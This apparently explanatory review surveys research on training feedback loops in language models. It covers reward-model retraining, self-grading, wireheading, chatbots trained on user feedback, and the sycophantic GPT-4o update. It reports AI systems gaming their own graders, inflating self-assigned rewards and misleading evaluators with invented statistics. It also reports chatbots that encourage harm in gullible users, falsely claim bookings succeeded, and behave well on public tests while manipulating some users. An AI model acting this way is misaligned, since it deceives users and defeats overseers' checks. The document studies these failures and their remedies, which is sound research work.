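By the second round, the policy supplying the replies used the keyword almost every time, so about 97 per cent of the new pairs had it in both replies. In such a pair, any bonus for the keyword adds equally to both scores and cancels out, so the reward model has to learn what else makes a reply better in order to predict the winner. As these pairs accumulated, the reward model probably came to rely more on quality and less on the keyword.

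The labels themselves did little to correct the error. The percentages imply that the first dataset held about 2,110 pairs in which only the chosen reply had the keyword, and about six in which only the rejected reply did. By the fifth round, the first group had grown to about 2,590 pairs, while the second still had about six. The new comparisons reduced the share of pairs that favoured the keyword without adding evidence against it. Gauthier and colleagues describe a similar process in alignment collapse, where the policy stops producing the outputs that would reveal the reward model's mistake.

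The bias was weaker, but quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. Hahm and colleagues attribute this to the strong link between quality and the keyword. Each round restarted from the original policy, whose good replies contained "AI" and whose bad ones didn't. Rewarding the keyword therefore also moved the policy away from its bad replies, and a weaker reward had less of this effect. The project page concludes that changing the reward model isn't enough, and that developers probably need to separate quality from the unwanted trait when they generate replies, label them or train on them.

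### Which choices make retraining work better

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining without a planted bias. They used a large, fixed reward model as the labeller and trained small reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on its choices. They varied what they carried over from one round to the next.

| What carries over | Options | Results after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds; the latest round; a fixed-size sample from every round | Using all rounds worked best, and the sample did slightly better than the latest round alone |
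| Reward models | The latest; the average score from all of them; the lowest score from any of them; one model with averaged weights | Similar results with small reward models; with larger ones, the average and lowest scores came close to the results of pooling all comparisons |
| Starting policy | The original; the latest; a blend of earlier policies | The original was most reliable, the blend improved steadily, and the latest failed to recover from early over-optimisation |

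Using all comparisons seems to work better mainly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, this method trained the reward model on four times as much data as the other methods did. A fixed-size sample drawn from every round gave little of the benefit.

Retraining helped most when the policy moved far from its starting point. In the first round, the labeller's score for the policy fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances whichever way the researchers combined the comparisons. Some error remained that the average scores did not show. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the learned model's and the labeller's scores, the mismatch still grew at large distances in every round.

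The choice of starting policy matters because a better reward model can't always fix a policy that has over-optimised. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average score from the labeller didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in its replies after prolonged training. Variety matters because the factor p × (1 − p) in Shapira and colleagues' formula is zero when every reply has a trait, so even a reward model that strongly penalises the trait has no alternative reply to reinforce. Starting again from the original policy restores the alternatives but discards any useful progress.

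### Lock-in or gradual repair

Wolf and colleagues' best method shows gradual repair, even though the theory of performative stability doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge. Conditions were favourable, because the labeller was consistent and the policy returned to its starting point every round. When the policy instead carried on from the previous round, the result was closer to lock-in, but only the policy got stuck, not the labeller's standards.

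In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the bias spread almost completely in the first three rounds, but it too was partly repaired by the end of the fifth. It is unclear whether the repair would last. A policy that uses the keyword less would again produce pairs in which only one reply contains it. If that reply were still usually the better one, the next reward model could learn to favour the keyword again, and the bias might rise and fall instead of disappearing.

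Retraining can also replace one fault with another. Baldo and colleagues listed the behaviours that their counselling policy had exploited, such as asking several questions at once. They then added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's original 30,000. In each new pair, the rejected reply showed at least one of these behaviours and the preferred reply showed none. A policy trained against the new reward model still improved at first and then got worse on an outside benchmark, mostly through different behaviours. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on test comparisons, at 78.48 and 78.61 per cent, so this decline could not have been predicted from test accuracy. They retrained only once, and they chose the preferred replies partly by their scores from the old reward model, which may have preserved some of its errors.

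Updating penalties during training gave better results. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of replies and could write a penalty for a suspicious pattern, which a second model then applied. With these penalties, the story-writing policy finished at 60.5 on the writing benchmark instead of 54.8. The method can only react to patterns that have already appeared, and "Okay" kept spreading until a penalty covered it.

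Hahm and colleagues could use matched pairs to expose the reward model's error because GPT-4.1's standards hadn't changed. This check would fail at a tampering equilibrium, because the labeller would choose the manipulative reply even in a matched pair.

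## Experiments in which a language model grades itself

Hahm and colleagues never trained their labeller. But when a language model uses the same weights to produce answers and to grade them, every update to the policy also updates the labeller.

### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced this method because they thought a frozen reward model would limit what a policy could learn. They first trained Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 sample evaluations that agreed with people's rankings. Each round then had four steps:

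1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model scores each answer out of five, three times over, and the researchers average the scores.
3. The researchers pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and use DPO to train the model towards the better one.
4. The updated model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

The judge's weights therefore stay fixed within a round and change between rounds. Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent. The model also became slightly better at judging pairs of answers. It agreed with people 81.7 per cent of the time, up from 78.7, although the new training data contained no examples of judging.

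Two rounds are too few to show where the process ends. The average answer more than doubled in length, which may partly explain the higher win rate, since judges tend to favour long answers. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. They left open whether the method could lead to reward hacking.

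### Wrong answers that pass

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that it could. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou ran this process twice, so the judge's weights changed between rounds. To measure accuracy, Zhou compared the model's final answers with the correct ones, which were not used in training.

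On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs. Accuracy was 0.21 before training and 0.20 after.

A short derivation shows how large this gap can get. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

pass rate = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting a from both sides gives

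gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Since f is at most 1 and m is at least 0, the gap is at most 1 − a. Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.507. After training the gap was 0.735, close to its limit of about 0.8. The bound follows directly from the fact that a judge can't pass more than all of the answers, but it shows that less accurate policies can have larger gaps. A policy that is right 90 per cent of the time can have a gap of at most 0.1.

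The pass rate could have risen because the judge became more lenient or because the answers became more convincing. Zhou tested this by giving the answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a subset of 128 test questions, the frozen copy accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers written before training and 89 per cent of those written after. This is mainly reward hacking, because the new answers exploited weaknesses that the judge already had. The wrong answers that passed were tidy and shorter than before, but their arithmetic was faulty. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap hardly changed.

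The answers also passed judges from other model families. These figures come from the run with the weakest effect:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without the correct answer scores how plausible an answer looks, and different models find similar things plausible. Requiring several judges to agree helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose that half of all wrong answers are convincing, and that each of two judges accepts 90 per cent of the convincing ones and 10 per cent of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. Both accept the same wrong answer 41 per cent of the time, compared with 25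 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, the figure rises from 41 to 81 per cent.

Zhou proves a general version of this. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, then so is any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. No such rule can reject the wrong answers that every judge finds plausible. Using agreement among all three judges as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that had no role in the training rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

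### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject an answer when uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge could see the policy's answer throughout, but the false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, about one wrong answer in the 128-question subset.

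The order matters because a judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 0.07. The judge that was merely told to solve the problem had a false acceptance rate of 0.719, about ten times that limit, so it can't have solved the problem independently of the answer it was shown.

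The remedy also worked during training. Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then rewarded the policy if the two answers matched. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

This approach needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that can be matched. In a test on programming problems, each judge picked from 16 candidate programs, and Zhou measured the gap between the judge's pass rate for the chosen programs and the share that passed hidden tests. Committing to a solution first cut the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Part of the benefit may come from extra reasoning. In a replication with a Gemma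 policy, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens (words or parts of words), while the judge that solved problems independently could write 2,048 and reason step by step.

The size of the main result depends on an artificial restriction: Zhou switched off the policy's extended reasoning and had it return only a final answer with a brief trace. This held its accuracy near 20 per cent on problems that the same model, acting as an independent judge, solved 93 per cent of the time. With reasoning switched on, the policy started at 84 per cent accuracy and the gap after training was only 0.086. The judge still accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers, but the policy gave few of them. Zhou ran the version with reasoning only once.

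The restriction also left the policy little room to improve, since even rewarding correct answers directly raised its accuracy by only 3 percentage points. The inflation isn't inevitable, because it appeared in only three of the five runs with the Gemma policy. But even when it could reason freely, the 1.7-billion-parameter model failed on the programming problems about 70 per cent of the time. Letting it pick the best of 16 of its own programs widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share that passed the hidden tests barely changed. This experiment used selection without training, so it doesn't show how a self-grading loop would develop on hard tasks.

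### When the grade is the reward

In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Zhou, training reinforced only the answers, and any change in the judge was a side effect. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) also reinforced the grades. They use "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement of reward. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

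They first give a condition under which manipulation beats honest work. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, some action always produces a reward of 1, and the agent can take that action in every state. Suppose also that the expected reward for an honest action never exceeds some r below 1. An agent that always manipulates earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. No policy can earn more. An agent that works honestly for one step earns at most r on that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so it falls short by at least

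1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

If honest summaries earn at most 0.2, for example, each honest step loses at least 0.8 in reward. A model that sets its own reward meets the first two conditions because it can always give itself the maximum. The proof concerns the best policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

To test whether it does, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: one-sentence news summaries, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and single-digit arithmetic. The weights changed every round, so the grader changed throughout training. They compared three conditions:

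- **Control:** the model gives no grade, and an external measure sets the reward.
- **Honest:** the model grades its answer, but the external measure still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade is the reward.

The Selfgrade and Honest conditions use the same prompts, so a difference between them comes from letting the grade set the reward. On summaries, the average grade exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest one. On film reviews, the gap in the Selfgrade condition was about 0.20. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic, where right answers are clear.

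When Llama set its own rewards for summarization, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the Control condition. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn a task and learn to overrate itself at the same time.

ROUGE, the external measure for the summaries, counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary can score low if it uses different words. Some of the 0.55 may therefore come from low ROUGE scores for good summaries instead of from overconfidence. The difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is better evidence of the reward's effect.

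Giving oneself full marks is an even simpler form of tampering than editing the files that compute a reward. In a forum post, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the researchers say this tampering isn't a large concern now, because developers usually filter self-evaluations before training on them. They worry more about future systems that learn continuously without supervision. They also expect two models grading each other to inflate their grades, since each model's reward would still depend on a grader that training can change.

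In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found similar leniency in a more practical system. One model answers a prompt, then checks its answer against a list of requirements, and the reward is the share of requirements it judges satisfied. The judge's weights change with every update, so the reward can rise because the answers improve or because the judge outputs "yes" more often, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. After 400 steps, the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, had fallen from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse".

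### Gains followed by collapse

Self-grading can also work very well before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same grade-school maths dataset that Zhou used. After each solution, they asked the model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. The judge used the policy's current weights, so it changed throughout training.

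Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, almost exactly matching that of a model trained with the correct answers. Zhou's policy gained nothing from judging itself on similar questions, probably because suppressing its reasoning left it little to learn. Rentschler and Roberts' policy could reason freely, and training could bring out an ability it largely had already.

When training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with repetitions of the final answer and empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models, three of them frozen, made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. In shorter runs, a frozen copy of the original model did about as well as the changing judge. Accuracy also peaked and then declined with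 two other frozen judges, so the policy can exploit a judge that doesn't change.

Giving the judge a few correct answers made a large difference. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the true answer on 10 per cent of prompts, accuracy stayed stable. At 1 per cent, accuracy declined slightly but didn't collapse. They suggest that these examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The form of the reward, which is the log-probability of the judge answering "Yes", may also help. A probability of 90 per cent gives a reward of −0.1, while 0.1 per cent gives −6.9. The policy can't see which prompts come with an answer, so a wrong answer that the judge usually accepts still risks a large penalty.

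Other methods use no judge and reward a model for consistent answers. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. The model's own answers set the standard, so the standard changes as the model trains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports early gains from this method, followed by a sudden jump in reward as accuracy on separate test questions collapsed.

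*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes one such run in which a small Qwen model, after 846 training steps, gave the final answer "0" to two unrelated science questions. For one of them, its reasoning had correctly found that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar. The reward was a perfect 1.0 because every attempt agreed on "0".

This is close to a tampering equilibrium. A lone correct answer would get no reward because it would disagree with the majority. When all attempts get the same reward, a method that compares them has nothing to reinforce. The main difference is that the scorer is a fixed counting rule instead of a learned reward model.

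Both the gains and the collapse follow from rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the log-probability it gives that answer. The latest policy is the judge, so the judge changes every round. If the KL penalty has a weight of 1 and the latest policy is also the reference, each round squares every probability and rescales them to sum to one. An answer that starts with a 60 per cent probability against a single rival rises to 69 per cent after one round, 84 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three.

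Fu and colleagues prove that with enough data, the influence of a starting model with low confidence in its answers fades exponentially over the rounds. They count an update as failing when the model gives its most probable answer a probability of at most one half, whether or not that answer is correct, so their guarantee covers the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that rewarding a model's own confidence helps where the model is already confident in the right answers. In the experiments, every method of this kind eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. Effects that carry over between questions may make the collapse worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that what training strengthens on one problem can spread to others, and that in label-free training, collapse grows with the number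 of problems. That could help explain how a single answer comes to replace all the others.

### When self-grading keeps working

Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient, but success also depends on how hard the judge is to exploit. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. In one task, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It learned to exploit three of the four judging prompts. With the fourth, most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20 per cent, as much as when a program checked its answers. The task suits self-grading because checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

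In a harder test, the model generated its own integration problems, solved them and judged the solutions. Its score on problems from a university competition rose to 43 per cent, an 8 per cent improvement, and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge was preventing further improvement. A stronger judge made exploitation less likely, but they leave open whether models will learn to exploit judges faster than judges learn to detect exploitation.

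A judge that changes can exceed that limit if some of its training comes from verdicts other than its own. Dash and colleagues stabilised their self-judging model by training it on labelled examples of correct judgements and on recent answers for which its repeated verdicts were consistent, and by penalising "yes" verdicts on answers that had failed overall. The runs below differ in length, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

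| Judge | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The policy itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the original policy | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a larger frozen model | 200 | 84.0% |

The frozen copy avoided the collapse, but the policy learned nothing from it. The safeguards allowed a modest gain, but a better judge helped much more. The labelled examples work somewhat like the reference data that kept the images from Wei and colleagues' generator varied, because they stay the same when the policy changes.

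*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also supports updating the judge during training. Training the judge along with the policy gave better results on all five benchmarks than freezing it. The frozen judge's error rate rose as the policy improved.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest run of improvement. One model, the Challenger, learns to write difficult tasks, and another, the Solver, learns to answer them. The judge is a separate reward model. The researchers retrain it in every round, but the policy's updates don't directly change its weights. They label its training pairs by how each answer was produced, without using the judge's scores. The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer well. An answer that the models assemble from subtasks counts as better than one the Solver writes in a single attempt.

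With a 4-billion-parameter model, performance rose through all ten rounds. The average score went from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. With a frozen judge, progress levelled off after about three rounds, and final scores were 1.7 points lower on the checkable tasks and 4.4 points lower on the open-ended ones. However, the judge started as an existing reward model that others had already trained on preferences.

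Chu and colleagues checked their labels with Claude Opus 4.8, a model outside the loop. It preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's in 88 per cent of pairs at first and about 66 per cent later, as the tasks became harder. Most of the labels favouring the assembled answers were initially wrong, since those answers won only 21 per cent of their comparisons in the first round. They won more than half from the fourth round onwards and eventually 70 to 80 per cent. Early in training, the judge therefore depended on the Solver-Challenger pairs to counter errors in the labels for assembled answers.

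## Evidence from users: simulated training, trials with people and deployed chatbots

Many chatbot services let users rate each reply with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which gives developers a free and constant supply of labels. When a model grades itself, training updates its judgement directly, but a chatbot can change its users' standards only through the replies they read.

### Training on simulated users

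In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots in four kinds of conversation, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models that played the users.

| Conversation | What pleases the simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user feels a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
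| Booking: the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the failure | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it | Leave out the risks |
| Politics: the user asks about a divisive topic | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the latest chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad instead of from pairs of replies. Like DPO, it needs no separate reward model.

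The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained for safety, and KTO could only reinforce replies the chatbot produced. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

Not every user would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users "gameable" and had the rest reward sound advice. Each conversation contained background clues about which kind of user the chatbot was talking to. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges in those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

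If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, 98 in 100 would disapprove when it encouraged harm, and training would suppress the behaviour. The background details let training reinforce a different reply for each group. The result also held when these details distinguished the groups by something other than gullibility. Paid labellers are less exposed to this kind of targeting, because the policy usually has no information about who will rate its reply.

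Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as the original model. The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying to therapy users. It nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, though it often also expressed willingness to manipulate users for their own benefit.

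The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round. Even at three quarters of the training data, this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talk, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests. Developers who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that got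 through. In the other two settings, the filter often failed to recognise the harm.

These experiments show that training can lead a chatbot to find and exploit a weakness in users' feedback. They don't show how common the weakness is, because the researchers wrote it into the simulated users. Those users' standards also stayed fixed. In the advice conversations, the chatbot could affect a user's later ratings by persuading them to try something harmful, but the next conversation began with a new user who had the same instructions.

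### People who approve wrong answers

Human evaluators have weaknesses of their own, so researchers don't need to add any. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences among chatbot responses and the other on people's judgements of similar answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

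They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether the models' outputs were correct. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
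|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more accurate after RLHF than before. Some wrong answers now cited invented statistics, and others defended the wrong choice more consistently. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full test set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the version written before RLHF.

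The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so they weren't being lazy. When the researchers used actual correctness as the reward instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

Wen and colleagues describe RLHF as weakening people's ability to evaluate. It did this by making the outputs harder to judge, not by changing the evaluators. The same people judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice.

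If developers retrained a reward model on these judgements, it would learn to accept convincing mistakes, and it might keep accepting them in later rounds of training. But evaluators who are fooled still want correct answers, so they would notice the mistakes if they had more time or an answer key. Their standards would drift only if reading the policy's replies changed how they judged later ones.

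### Flattery and changes of opinion

A chatbot's replies can change what people think about other things. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three trials with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI-written reply that supported or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot.

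| Trial | Effect of support on belief in being right | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first trial | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second trial | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects are differences on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support. Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use the source of those replies again.

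In one trial, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants thought less of the reply when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much.

The trials had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the results combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Each participant's opinion of a conflict changed, but the researchers didn't test whether that change affected how the participant rated later replies.

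### Judgements that change over weeks

Longer trials come closer to testing this. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to four groups. Three groups each discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks, and the fourth used no chatbot.

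People with the flattering version found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did. But of the ratings participants gave after each session, only how well they felt the chatbot understood them rose over time. It rose slightly in both groups, and faster with flattery. The other ratings stayed flat or fell a little. If three weeks of flattery had made people value it much more, their helpfulness ratings should have risen too.

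The two groups did differ in other attitudes by the end. People in the flattering group were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people in the neutral group, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Their preference for taking personal problems to friends and family rather than the chatbot was also 0.37 points weaker, a difference that appeared early and lasted throughout the trial.

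Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 other people try all three versions briefly, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. These people had exchanged only a few messages with each version, so they probably had this preference already. Offering people the same choice before and after weeks of flattery would show whether exposure strengthens the preference.

In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks increasingly turned to it as an "oracle" on subjective personal questions. The corresponding rise with a balanced chatbot was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two trends, so the rise in the sycophantic group alone does not establish that flattery caused it.

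The clearest evidence of a change in users' later choices comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In a study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, they asked participants whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a person, to discuss personal issues. Participants could choose both.

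| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

Two shorter experiments found the same pattern. After a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience, 70.1 per cent of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. Talking to an AI made people more likely to choose one next time even if they had originally asked for a person.

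Exposure caused the change in these experiments, but not necessarily through manipulation. After the five-minute conversations, people rated the AI's emotional support higher than they had expected to, so some may simply have corrected a mistaken expectation. In the month-long study, people whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose AI afterwards, but this is only a correlation because the researchers didn't control how much validation each person received.

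After allowing for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one, a shift of 1.1 in log-odds. This shift can be compared loosely with the influence coefficient in the two-answer loop, which must be above 4 for a second stable state when the KL penalty has a weight of 1. A weight of 0.1 would raise the effective coefficient from 1.1 to 11, but lock-in would still require exposure to turn a minority preference for manipulative answers into a majority one. The comparison is also limited because Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would talk to, not which reply they preferred.

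*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with biased AI systems changed participants' judgements and amplified their own biases. The amplification was greater than when people interacted with one another. People who acquire a bias this way could pass it on if they later label training data.

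### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Companies have already trained chatbots on their users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the "Love" reaction in its Meta AI chatbot. Users give this reaction to about one message in a thousand. The researchers fitted a reward model to a million examples, then trained a new chatbot using that model and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

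In a live test, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than a version that ignored them. At the usual rate, that would raise hearts from 1 to about 1.3 per thousand messages. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7 per cent more. The new chatbots sounded more cheerful but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Over-optimisation also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts when ending a conversation warmly, so a warm farewell was an easy way for the chatbot to invite them.

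Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But the model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward model to offset this.

The live test showed how users reacted to the new chatbot, but not whether the chatbot changed their tastes or what a reward model would learn from the additional hearts.

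### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

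The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training in more detail. GPT-4o learned from several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

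An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If thumbs make up a tenth of the total reward, the honest reply leads by 0.6 points. If they make up three tenths, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

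OpenAI's checks before the release gave conflicting results:

- **Offline tests** generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new model.
- **Expert testers** didn't explicitly report sycophancy, but some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, but the trial measured success partly by the same thumbs ratings that the new reward signal used, so it wasn't an independent check. The expert testers provided a more independent one, and OpenAI now says it should have paid more attention to them.

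OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after monitoring use of the model, user feedback and internal signals, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

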